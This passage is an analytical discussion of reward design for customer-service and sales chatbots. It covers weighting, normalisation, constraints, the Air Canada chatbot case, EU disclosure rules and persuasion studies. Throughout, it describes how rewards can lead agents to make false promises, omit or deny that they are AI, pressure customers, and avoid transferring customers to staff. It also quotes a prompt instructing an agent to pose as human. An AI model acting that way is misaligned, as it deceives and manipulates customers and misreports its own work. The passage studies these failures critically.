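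A bank may also have reason to penalize a missed transfer more than an unnecessary one, since fraud alerts are among the requests that need a human. If a missed transfer does nine times as much harm, the agent should transfer the customer when the probability that she needs a human is above 10%. With equal penalties, it would transfer her only when that probability is above 50%.

The researchers chose the weights because training was stable in early runs, and they left it to later work to study how different weights change the agent's behaviour. Stable training means the agent keeps learning, but it doesn't show whether a bank would accept the trade-offs the weights imply.

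The test results also depend partly on the weights. The share of the 12 test conversations that passed rose from 25% to 50%, but a conversation needed a total reward of at least 2 points to pass, so changing the weights could change the pass rate even if the agent behaved the same way. The rate at which the agent chose the right tool doesn't depend on the weights, and it rose from 75% to 100%. Twelve conversations are a very small sample, though, and the agent succeeded only 62% of the time against the final version of the misleading customer.

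### What equal weights hide

ByteDance's OlaMind, the service chatbot that reduced transfers to staff in live tests, had a reward with nine terms. Gao and colleagues gave seven of them a weight of 1, correct format a weight of 0.2, and hallucination a weight of 3.

Equal weights, like any others, determine how much of a gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another. The scores for dialogue quality, policy compliance and tool use each run from 0 to 1, and a hallucination subtracts 3. One hallucination therefore offsets the gain from raising all three scores from 0 to 1.

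One of the terms with a weight of 1 is itself based on a weighted sum. For each training example, a language model writes a checklist, or rubric, and gives each item its own weight. In a published example, a user asks how many accounts one identity card can verify. An accurate answer is worth 5 points, a friendly tone 3 and a suitable form of address 2, so tone and address together count as much as accuracy. If the judge simply adds up the points, a friendly, short reply with the wrong number would lose the 5 points for accuracy and 4 for completeness, but it could still earn 15 of the 24 available.

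In the full reward, that reply loses 9/24, or about 0.38 points, through the checklist and 3 points if the hallucination judge flags it. The separate penalty is eight times as large, so it provides most of the incentive to keep answers true. The judge's verdicts matched those of human experts in 82.6% of cases.

Gao and colleagues tested the terms by removing them one at a time. Without the risk term, the rate of serious business risks, such as promises the company can't keep, rose from 8.7% to 16.2%. Without the hallucination term, the hallucination rate rose from 19.7% to 32.7% in the paper's table, though its text gives 27.7%. Removing the hallucination term raised dialogue quality only from 4.03 to 4.07 out of 5, so the penalty on hallucinations lowered quality very little.

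These tests show that the terms have an effect, but they compare a weight of 3 only with a weight of 0. A weight of 2 or 6 might have worked better. Even with the heavy penalty, the final model hallucinated only slightly less than the starting model, at 19.7% against 23.7%. An earlier training stage based on the dialogues of expert staff had raised the rate to 43.9%, which training with the reward first had to reverse.

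OlaMind's reward has no term for avoiding transfers to staff, so such a term can't explain why transfers fell in the live tests. This makes it more likely that they fell because OlaMind solved more of the customers' problems.

### Scores for replies and scores for sales

A reward term's influence depends on its weight and on how much it varies. Suppose the phone company gives 40 points for a sale, which happens in 5% of chats, and up to 1 point for the clarity of a reply. The standard deviation is about 8.7 for the sale reward and 0.3 for the clarity score. If the company adds the two and divides by the standard deviation of the total, a sale produces an advantage of about 4.4, while a reply one standard deviation clearer than average gains about 0.03. The chatbot will learn very little about clarity because clarity changes the reward far less than whether the customer happened to buy.

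Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, address this problem with a method called DuCA. They work at Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, and at four universities. Their sales agent receives a turn-level reward for every reply and a session-level reward at the end:

$$r_{\text{turn}} = \begin{cases} \exp\left(-\dfrac{(L-30)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) & \text{if the reply passes the checks} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

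$$R_{\text{session}} = \alpha \cdot \text{sale} - \beta \cdot \text{violations}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the reply in tokens, so a reply of 30 tokens earns the full point. The checks measure how much the reply repeats itself or earlier turns, and how closely it follows a standard sales script. Under the rule as printed, a reply passes if it meets either limit, so a repetitive reply avoids the penalty if it departs from the script. Violations include forbidden terms and false promises. The paper doesn't give the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so readers can't tell how many false promises one sale offsets.

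Unlike basic GRPO, DuCA also divides the credit for a sale among replies. At each point in the conversation, one trained model predicts the future turn-level rewards and another predicts the session-level reward. With no discounting, a reply's advantage is the reward that follows it minus the prediction made before it. Suppose a sale is worth 4 points, and the predicted reward is 0.8 before the third reply and 3.6 before the sixth. If the customer buys, the third reply gets an advantage of 3.2 and the sixth only 0.4, because the sale was almost certain by then. The third reply still gets credit for whatever the fourth and fifth achieved, and dividing credit this way depends on accurate predictions.

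DuCA then normalises the two sets of advantages separately before adding them:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{turn}} = \frac{A_{\text{turn}} - \mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}} \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{session}} = \frac{A_{\text{session}} - \mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}$$

$$A_{\text{total}} = w_{\text{turn}} \hat{A}_{\text{turn}} + w_{\text{session}} \hat{A}_{\text{session}}$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from the current batch of training data, and Yang and colleagues set both weights to 1. In the phone company's example, an unusually clear reply would now gain a full point from the turn-level term.

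A drawback of separate normalisation is that the company no longer controls the exchange rate directly. Doubling both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ has no effect, since the standard deviation doubles too. The exchange rate also drifts during training. If the chatbot's conversion rate rises from 5% to 20%, the standard deviation of the sale reward nearly doubles, and each sale counts for about 45% less than before. Conversely, a term counts for more when it nearly stops varying. If almost every reply is close to 30 tokens, dividing by a very small standard deviation can turn a difference of one or two tokens into a large advantage.

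### What DuCA's results show

All the results come from conversations with a simulated customer. A model judge decides whether the customer means to buy.

| Training method | Conversion | Compliance (out of 100) | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of past dialogues only | 22.23% | 59.11 | 35.87% |
| GRPO | 22.88% | 65.40 | 15.29% |
| GDPO | 22.51% | 68.53 | 17.22% |
| DuCA | 24.44% | 66.72 | 2.71% |
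| DuCA without separate normalisation | 24.13% | 64.09 | 1.68% |

The chatbot trained with DuCA sold more than the one trained with GRPO and repeated itself far less. It also had a lower "identity detection rate", which the paper counts as an improvement. This rate is apparently the share of customers who notice they are talking to a machine.

The last row casts doubt on the explanation. Removing the separate normalisation lowered conversion by only 0.31 points, leaving 1.25 of DuCA's 1.56-point lead over GRPO. If the sale reward had been outweighing the turn-level terms, repetition should have increased without the normalisation, but it fell from 2.71% to 1.68%. GDPO, which also normalises rewards separately, had slightly lower conversion and slightly more repetition than GRPO.

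Yang and colleagues explain the problem in two opposite ways. Their theory is that large sale rewards overwhelm the turn-level rewards, but when they discuss the variant without normalisation, they write that steady turn-level rewards dilute the signal from sales. Either can happen, depending on the size of the sale reward. Over ten turns, the turn-level rewards can total between −20 and 10 points, which could far outweigh a sale worth 1 point but not one worth 100. Readers can't tell which case applied without knowing $\alpha$.

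Most of the improvement probably comes from another difference between DuCA and GRPO, plausibly the way DuCA assigns credit to individual replies. The paper doesn't test the effect of credit assignment separately. It also reports no margins of error, so the 0.31 points may be due to chance.

The simulated customer is backed by better evidence than most. Across 50 combinations of product category and customer type, the simulated conversion rate had a correlation of 0.97 with the rate in real sales calls. The simulator therefore reproduces which sales are easier and which are harder, but an agent that learns to sell more to it may not sell more to real people.

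The phone company's easiest precaution is to measure how much each term varies across sampled conversations before training starts. If the sale term varies thirty times as much as the clarity term, the company can raise the clarity weight or lower the sales weight, and still know what trade-off it has chosen between them.

### Weights from customer surveys

Instead of guessing the weights, a company can estimate them from what customers report. This is the idea behind PARADISE, a method that Walker applied to ELVIS, the telephone service that read out email. At the end of each call, Walker computed a satisfaction score from the completion of the task and the caller's answers to a survey. A linear regression then predicted the score from measures that the system could log by itself:

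$$\hat{S} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots + b_n x_n$$

The coefficients $b_1$ to $b_n$ are the weights. They estimate, for example, the difference in satisfaction points associated with a completed task or with one more misunderstood request. In 219 calls, the measures that predicted satisfaction were task completion, speech recognition quality, how often callers interrupted, and how often the system rejected what they said. Together they explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and the model predicted about as well on calls that weren't used to fit it.

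A company could use the fitted formula to compute a reward for every call, including those without a survey. Walker's system instead learned from the actual satisfaction scores, according to Frampton and Lemon. In 18 calls with six new callers, the learned policy raised satisfaction, though the increase was only just statistically significant ($p$ = 0.047).

Using the formula as a reward would be riskier than using the survey itself. The coefficients describe which measures correlated with satisfaction in the recorded calls, and a measure can be a symptom of what bothers callers rather than the cause. Suppose callers interrupt because the system talks too long, so frequent interruptions predict low satisfaction. A system trained on the formula could raise its reward by making interruptions impossible, which would annoy callers even more. The formula also leaves 61% of the variation in satisfaction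 unexplained, so it could miss much of the behaviour that customers dislike.

Surveys can't supply all the weights. Customers don't know what an employee's time costs, and they may be just as satisfied with a refund they weren't owed. The phone company could use a survey to set the relative weights of the things customers notice, and set the weights on its own costs in euros.

### A reward of one or zero

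Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided weights in *MUA-RL*. Their agent, also from Meituan, receives 1 point if it completes the customer's task in line with its instructions and 0 otherwise. They argue that giving points for correct formats or tool calls discourages an agent from trying things out and lets it collect points without solving the problem.

A pass-or-fail reward still reflects a judgement about what matters, because the agent must meet every condition for success and gets no credit for anything else. The original test that the training tasks came from also required the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement because it made learning to use the tools harder. Their agent can therefore earn the full point for changing an order correctly even if it doesn't answer the customer's question about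 it.

During training, the agent transferred fewer and fewer customers to a human. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it learned to rely less on tools that contribute little to the task. But the reward alone would also produce this change. A transfer earns 0 points unless it is the right outcome, so attempting the task is better even with a 1% chance of completing it. The phone company's chatbot had the same incentive to avoid transfers when problems solved by staff earned nothing.

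The method seems to teach skills that carry over to other tasks. The largest model was tested on telecommunications tasks that were not part of the reinforcement learning, again with simulated customers. Its success rate was 28.3%, compared with 24.8% for the starting model and 19.3% for the model trained only to imitate example conversations.

### Weights that change during the conversation

A designer may also want different weights at different stages. Early in a chat, a clear and polite reply may matter most, while later the agent should steer towards a solution or a sale. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization*, put this into a system called GOPO. It has an expert agent, which chooses a strategy for each turn from a list of skills, and a customer service agent, which writes the reply. They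 share the reward

$$R_t = w_t^E R_t^E + w_t^A R_t^A$$

where $R_t^E$ scores the strategy and $R_t^A$ the reply. The weight on strategy grows from turn to turn, and the weight on the reply always stays above zero.

The strategy score measures how closely the chosen skills match a list that a teacher model wrote in advance, with more credit for the skills at the top. On a list of five skills, the first accounts for about 68% of the maximum score. The strategy score doesn't record whether the customer bought anything. The reply score is itself a weighted sum of four ratings from GPT-4, so GOPO has weights at two levels, and only the upper-level weights change during the conversation.

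Weights that change during a conversation give an agent an incentive, absent with fixed weights, to reach the turns where its stronger skill counts for more. For example, an agent might score 0.9 for strategy and 0.6 for its replies in every turn. If the weights on strategy and replies are 0.2 and 0.8 in the first turn and 0.8 and 0.2 in the tenth, it earns 0.66 points for the first turn and 0.84 for the tenth, so it gains by prolonging the conversation if it can. The penalty for an impolite reply is also only a quarter as large in the tenth turn as in the first, although a customer who has already been waiting may mind it more.

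In tests on an e-commerce dataset, GOPO scored 0.924 on Xu and colleagues' own measure of task success, compared with 0.858 for training with PPO. The two systems differ in the agent's structure as well as the reward, so the comparison can't show whether the shifting weights helped.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Even a company that knows exactly what it wants may find that no set of weights produces it. Suppose the phone company can choose among three policies, whose results are invented for this example.

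| Policy | Customers who buy a plan | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Push the plan | 30% | 40% |
| Balance both goals | 18% | 60% |
| Repair first | 10% | 90% |

Let a solved problem count 1 point and a sale $w$ points. For 100 customers, the pushy, balanced and repair policies then score 30$w$ + 40, 18$w$ + 60 and 10$w$ + 90 points respectively. The balanced policy beats the pushy one only if $w$ is below 1.67, and it beats the repair policy only if $w$ is above 3.75. No value of $w$ meets both conditions, so training will never choose the balanced policy. Training favours repairing first when $w$ is below 2.5 and pushing the plan when it is above, so a small change in the weight can reverse the chatbot's behaviour.

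A company that wants to treat everyone decently may prefer the balanced policy, even though a mix of the other two can do at least as well on average in both sales and problems solved. If the company used the pushy policy for 40% of customers, chosen at random, and the repair policy for the rest, it would sell to 18% of customers and solve 70% of problems. But the customers who got the pushy policy would have only a 40% chance of having their problem solved.

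Weights can't reliably produce the mixture either. At exactly $w$ = 2.5, the two extreme policies and every mixture of them earn the same reward, so training could end at any of them. At every other value, one of the extreme policies earns the most. If the company wants to sell as many plans as it can while solving at least 70% of problems, it has to state the 70% as a constraint.

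## Limits that sales and savings may not outweigh

An agent that is penalised for bad behaviour will still misbehave if the reward exceeds the penalty, whereas a constraint rules out the behaviour however much reward it would bring. Suppose a false claim about a plan's price raises a phone company chatbot's chance of making a sale from 20% to 35%. If a sale earns 4 points, the claim gains the chatbot 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 points on average. A penalty of 0.5 points won't stop it, but a penalty of 1 point will. If the company later doubles the weight on sales, the claim gains 1.2 points and the 1-point penalty no longer works. Someone who changes the weight for an unrelated reason may therefore bring back false claims without meaning to.

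Some researchers give deceptive sales tactics a numerical penalty that other behaviour can offset. *IB-RL* (2026) adjusts three scores according to what a telesales agent does. A false "lowest price", an exaggerated guarantee or made-up urgency lowers one score by 0.15 and leaves the other two unchanged. A reply with verifiable evidence raises that score by 0.07, so three such replies more than make up for a false claim.

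### A penalty that moves

To state a constraint, the company needs a second number besides the reward. Researchers call it the cost, though it can count anything that the company wants to limit, such as vouchers or unsolved problems. The task is then a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \delta$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the average reward per conversation under the policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is the average cost, and $\delta$ is the limit. Methods such as GRPO can only increase a single number, so designers turn the constraint back into a penalty, but one whose size $\lambda$ changes during training. The combined expression is called the Lagrangian:

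$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \delta\big)$$

For any given $\lambda$, the agent trains on its reward minus $\lambda$ for every unit of cost. While the cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and the minimisation pushes $\lambda$ up. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero. The simplest rule for this is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - \delta)\big)$$

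where $k$ counts the rounds of training and $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty moves.

The phone company can apply this to the two extreme policies from its earlier example. Pushing the plan sells it to 30% of customers and solves 40% of problems, while repairing first sells it to 10% and solves 90%. The company wants at most 30% of problems to stay unsolved. Suppose a sale counts 1 point and $\eta$ is 0.5. $\lambda$ starts at zero, so the agent pushes the plan. This leaves 60% of problems unsolved, so $\lambda$ grows by 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. After three such rounds $\lambda$ is 0.45, above the 0.4 at which the two policies tie, so repairing first now scores higher. Repairing first leaves only 10% of problems unsolved, so $\lambda$ drops by 0.10 to 0.35 and the agent goes back to pushing the plan.

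Over many rounds, the agent pushes the plan 40% of the time and repairs first the rest of the time, which solves exactly 70% of problems on average. But if training stops in a round when the agent is pushing the plan, the company launches a chatbot that solves only 40% of problems. A language model's behaviour changes more gradually, so it may settle between the two, but the penalty can still swing back and forth.

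### A budget for vouchers

Researchers at the delivery company Meituan used a version of this method in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, published in February 2026. Their system, InteractCS-RL, trains an agent to handle complaints about food that arrives late, damaged, incomplete or wrong. The agent can't give refunds or send the meal again. In each turn it writes a reply and either continues the chat or issues a voucher. It may issue vouchers in at most 30% of conversations.

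A language model plays the customers. Each customer has one of 43 personality profiles, which the researchers drew from real service records, and one of four kinds of demand, ranging from a full refund and nothing less to a simple acknowledgement. At the end of the chat, the simulated customer also rates its own satisfaction, and this rating goes into the reward. A second model scores every reply on points such as whether the agent gathered the facts before offering anything. The score for turn $t$ of conversation $i$, before normalisation, is

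$$R_{i,t} = \text{satisfaction}_i + \text{reply score}_{i,t} - \lambda \cdot v_{i,t}$$

where $v_{i,t}$ is 1 if the agent issues a voucher in that turn and 0 otherwise.

To reduce the swings in $\lambda$, the researchers use a PID controller, a device that engineers also use to keep machines at a set temperature or speed:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \text{clip}\Big(\lambda_k + K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1}),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\Big)$$

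The error $e_k$ is the current voucher rate minus the 30% limit. The first term responds to the current excess, the second to the excess that has built up since training began, and the third to how fast the excess is changing. "Clip" keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a maximum, which Meituan set at 5.

Suppose the limit is 30% and the voucher rate is 50%, then 40%, then 30%, with invented settings of 0.2 for $K_P$, 0.1 for $K_I$ and zero for $K_D$. The penalty rises from 0 to 0.06, then 0.11, then 0.14. It still rises in the third step, when the agent has just reached the limit, because the excess from the first two steps still counts. In Meituan's training runs, the agents gave out many vouchers at first, cut back sharply during the first 40 steps and then slowly gave out more again. With a 30% limit, the rate settled at about 28%. With a 20% limit, the agent hit the limit a second time,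 and the penalty jumped again between steps 60 and 80. The rate then settled at about 20%.

The researchers then tested different versions of their smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters. They ran each test three times, using 80 simulated customers.

| Penalty for vouchers in training | Voucher rate | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adaptive, with the PID controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

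With the adaptive penalty but no PID controller, the model issued vouchers in 34.5% of conversations. The full method had the highest customer satisfaction and came closest to the 30% limit, but exceeded it by 0.8 points. Chance could explain that excess in 240 conversations, but it is a less convincing explanation for the same model's 34.6% rate on an easier set of customers. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, stayed within the limit on both sets, at 27.5% and 28.7%, and had higher satisfaction (3.05 and 3.21).

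The researchers report only one fixed penalty value, which was evidently too high. A lower one might also have ended near 30%, so these results don't show that a fixed penalty is bound to do worse. The adaptive method's main advantage is that nobody has to find the right value by trial and error.

Satisfaction was higher with the adaptive penalty than with no penalty, which is also odd because an agent that can give vouchers freely has every option the restricted agent has. Ratings varied by about 0.1 between repeated tests, so part of the gap may be noise. The penalty may also have led the agent to find other ways to calm customers. More vouchers didn't guarantee happier customers in this simulation. GPT-4.1, without special training, issued them in 70% of conversations and got a rating of 1.91.

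If 40% of complaints deserve a voucher, even an agent with perfect judgement would have to turn down a quarter of the deserving customers to stay within the 30% budget, and the budget doesn't determine which ones. Under Meituan's prompt, compensation isn't mandatory for any user. The guidelines for scoring replies favour offering it proactively to highly cooperative customers, to build loyalty, and firmly refusing unreasonable demands from hostile ones. Both guidelines require the agent to establish first that the customer wasn't at fault, but two people with the same cold meal could still get different treatment because one of them was ruder.

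### Limits for every conversation

InteractCS-RL also has a rule that the agent may issue only one voucher per conversation. Without this rule, an agent could meet the 30% budget and still give one customer five vouchers. Meituan states the rule in the prompt, and the model that scores replies penalizes a second offer. These measures discourage a second voucher but don't make it impossible. The phone company could prevent a second credit in the same chat by having its payment system refuse it.

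In theory, limiting the average violation to zero would rule out every violation, since the average can't be zero if even one conversation breaks the rule, but training can't guarantee this. With a limit of zero, the error is never negative, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ keeps rising until it reaches its maximum. After that, the penalty is fixed, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation prevents sales from making up for it, but the customer has still received the forbidden message.

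Testing can't prove that violations never happen. If a company reads 1,000 conversations and finds no violations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a chatbot with 100,000 conversations a month, that would be up to about 300 violations a month.

A rule that must hold in every conversation therefore needs a block in the software that checks each message or action before it takes effect. The block should also run during training. Otherwise the chatbot will learn tactics that the block stops once it serves real customers, and it won't have practised what to do when the software rejects its reply. But blocks work only for what code can check. Code can compare "20 euros a month" with the price list, but it can't reliably tell whether "you'll hardly notice the cost" is fair to a particular customer.

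To decide whether a rule should be a fixed limit or be weighed against sales, managers can ask how many extra sales would make one violation acceptable. They can give a sensible answer for a voucher budget, because the company can afford to exceed it in a week when a storm delays every delivery. The company would have trouble defending any number for a false statement about a refund.

### Prices and refunds

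*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, concerns a chatbot's misstatement of an airline's refund policy. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the same message linked to a page that ruled out such claims, but Moffatt didn't read it. The airline's staff later refused the refund.

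Air Canada argued that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and didn't accept this. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that the tribunal found the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation, roughly the difference between the two fares, plus interest and fees.

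The link to the correct page didn't protect the airline, because customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court. It handled the case as a small claim in British Columbia, so courts needn't follow its decision, and a warning or different facts might change the outcome. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that it can disown the answers its website's chatbot gives.

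The company would also be unwise to rely on subtracting expected damages from the chatbot's reward. If each false promise of a refund brings in 20 dollars of extra profit, and one misled customer in 200 goes to a tribunal and wins 650 dollars, the expected damages are 3.25 dollars per promise. The chatbot would still learn to keep making false promises, because most customers who lose money this way never make a claim.

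Air Canada could have blocked its chatbot's wrong answer, since the correct rule was already on its website. The phone company can have its software insert prices, deadlines and refund terms from a database instead of letting the chatbot write them. Anything the chatbot still writes about these subjects in its own words must agree with the database before the customer sees it.

Promises about what will happen next need a similar check. In a conversation that *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* presents as a success, a customer complains about a cold chocolate pudding and only wants the restaurant to know. The agent promises to report this immediately, but it selects the action "chat", and its only other option is a voucher. Nothing in the published conversation shows that anyone contacted the restaurant. The model judge still gave the agent full marks, and the researchers call it virtually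 free of hallucinations. The agent stayed within its voucher budget, but that had no bearing on whether its promise was true.

### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has imposed this duty since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Sidley, the main rule for chatbots is that people must learn that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) announced guidance on Article 50 two weeks before the article took effect. The guidance is not binding, according to CMS's *EU AI Act transparency*.

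Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the notice must be clear, accessible and given no later than the first interaction. This part of Article 50 applies to providers, the companies that supply an AI system, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes in *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*. A business that buys its chatbot should therefore check whether the vendor has built in the notice. In the United States, California's B.O.T. Act of 2018 also requires automated callers to identify themselves, according to *FEND* (2026), a paper on sales and service calls by voice AI.

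A reward for sales can work against this duty. Suppose the notice reduces the phone company's sales from 20% of chats to 17%. At 4 points for a sale, this lowers the chatbot's average reward by 0.12 points per chat. If the chatbot writes its own greeting, it will leave the notice out of some sampled conversations. Those conversations will score slightly higher on average, so training will make the omission more likely. The company can avoid this by having the chat window display the notice before the chatbot writes anything. Every conversation in a training group then contains the notice, so training can't favour conversations without it.

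The chatbot could still contradict the notice by claiming to be Laura from the billing department. The prompt for Meituan's agent similarly tells it never to reveal that it is an AI and to act purely as a human staff member, though it also tells the agent not to fabricate facts. The scores used in training don't cover whether the agent hides its identity, but the test does. Up to 4 of the test's 28 points for communication depend on it, and an agent that writes "I am an AI assistant" gets zero for the first two. If such an agent served customers in the EU, the app would have to display a notice, and the agent would have instructions to contradict it.

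### What disclosure changes

Companies that fear the notice will reduce their sales can take some comfort from a recent experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive chatbot about a policy, such as a proposed law, and measured their support for it before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade.

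| What people saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made practically no difference, and the test was precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points either way. People had noticed the label, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. It probably made so little difference because people knew they had been talking to a chatbot even without it. At least 98% of every group knew this, including the group that saw no label.

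The experiment is weaker evidence about sales. It measured opinions, and participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so it couldn't show whether a notice makes people leave at once. On a phone call, where a good synthetic voice can pass for a person, people may also learn from the notice that they're talking to a machine. The results apply best to a chat window on a company's website, because most visitors there probably expect a machine.

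The third group reacted to the chatbot's aim. They found the conversation more manipulative, thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it. A company that trains its chatbot to sell may therefore lose more by disclosing that aim than by disclosing that the chatbot is a machine. The AI label alone gives customers little protection against persuasion.

### A lower identity detection rate

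Yang and colleagues count the lower "identity detection rate" of their DuCA sales agent as an improvement, but their paper doesn't define the rate, even in the appendix. It could depend on the simulated customer's replies, a judge's opinion or something else.

| Agent | Identity detection rate | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of past dialogues only | 10.59% | 22.23% |
| GRPO | 9.28% | 22.88% |
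| GDPO | 8.41% | 22.51% |
| DuCA | 6.11% | 24.44% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without sales training | 2.50% | 22.85% |

The paper doesn't show that training taught the agent to hide that it was an AI. The detection rate isn't part of the reward, and Yang and colleagues connect a high rate with robotic replies and a low one with more professional conversations. An agent that stops repeating itself may seem more human without making any false claim. The figures also don't suggest that avoiding detection increases sales, because DeepSeek-R1 had by far the lowest rate and sold less than the DuCA agent.

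If a company compares chatbot versions by how often customers notice that the seller is a machine, and treats a lower rate as better, it would prefer a chatbot that denies being a machine over one that answers honestly. In a service that tells all customers at the start that they are talking to a machine, the rate would be close to 100% and useless for comparing versions. The company could instead ask customers, after telling them, whether the replies were clear and natural.

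Training a chatbot to sound more natural may make it solve fewer problems. Meituan's *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025) describes a service system that the company already uses in its app, with more human-like dialogue as one of its training aims. In one comparison, training with a learned judge of dialogue quality raised the share of replies with full marks from 62.86% to 69.28%, but the solution rate fell from 78.57% to 72.14%.

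### Pressure and manipulation

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a chatbot can steer people's choices. The researchers invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others asked a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading language models.

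| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

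The last column is an average accuracy score, in which anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. The warning and labels lowered the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about seven. At the upper end of that margin, they would have removed about a third of the 39 points that persuasion added over the search page.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure was more effective, perhaps because people read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. The two studies also differ in subject, and people's choice of a free book may be easier to shift than their political opinions.

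The harm from the persuasion is harder to measure. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the promotion, though the share fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuading chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. But a phone contract costs more than a free e-book, and a customer may pay for the wrong plan for months before learning about a cheaper one.

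Since labels left most of the effect in place, the phone company should limit what the chatbot may do to win a sale. Software can enforce some rules in every chat. It can reject any deadline that doesn't match the end date of a real offer, block a second pitch after the customer declines the first, and show the cheapest plan that covers her usage beside the chatbot's recommendation.

Subtler pressure, such as describing the cheaper plan in a discouraging way, is hard to detect with code, so the company may have to settle for limiting how often it occurs on average. Reviewers or a model judge can mark the conversations that contain undue pressure, and the share they mark becomes the constrained quantity in the Lagrangian, with a limit close to zero. If the judge misses half of the cases, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 2%, and training may push the chatbot towards the kinds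 of pressure that the judge misses.

### Access to staff

In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, 200 of the phone company's customers reached an employee, and another 100 asked for one without success. Suppose the company now requires a transfer whenever a customer asks for it. If nothing else changes, the share of chats that go to staff rises from 20% to 30%. At 4 euros per conversation, the extra transfers cost 400 euros, which reduces the chatbot's saving over using staff alone from 3,100 euros to 2,700. The net cost may be lower, since 64 of those 100 customers came back within a week when they weren't transferred.

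The new rule can conflict with a fixed limit on transfers. If the company caps transfers at 20% but 30% of customers need or want an employee, no policy can satisfy both. The penalty for transfers would keep climbing, and the chatbot could reduce transfers only by getting fewer people to ask. It might solve more problems before customers lose patience, which is what the company wants. But it might also avoid mentioning that staff are available, or wear customers down until they leave.

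The company should therefore drop the cap and treat staff time as an ordinary cost in the reward, with a weight that reflects the 4 euros. The software should then guarantee the right to a transfer through a button that is always visible in the chat window and takes the customer straight to the queue. The chatbot cannot hide the button or ask her for more details first.

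## One support agent's reward, revised version by version

The phone company is invented, but a real company, T-Tech, has published what happened each time it changed its support agent's reward. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* compares a dozen versions of the reward, from a single measure to a formula with caps, penalties and ten separate checks. The agent answers questions from a bank's customers about its referral programme, which pays a bonus for inviting a friend. For example, customers ask whether they can still get the bonus if the friend signed up without the referral link.

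### The agent and its test

The agent can look up a customer's applications and offers and search the programme's rules, but it can't change anything in an account. After each customer message it returns one of four outcomes: an answer, a clarifying question, a transfer to staff, or an exit, which returns the customer to the general chat service if they have changed the subject. The software records the type of outcome, so the researchers can see when a new reward makes the agent avoid answering.

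Training uses 4,270 recorded conversations and no simulated customer. The agent writes eight versions of the next reply, and GRPO compares their rewards. The company wanted to raise containment, the share of conversations closed without staff. Containment isn't in the reward, and the recordings couldn't have shown how new replies would affect it.

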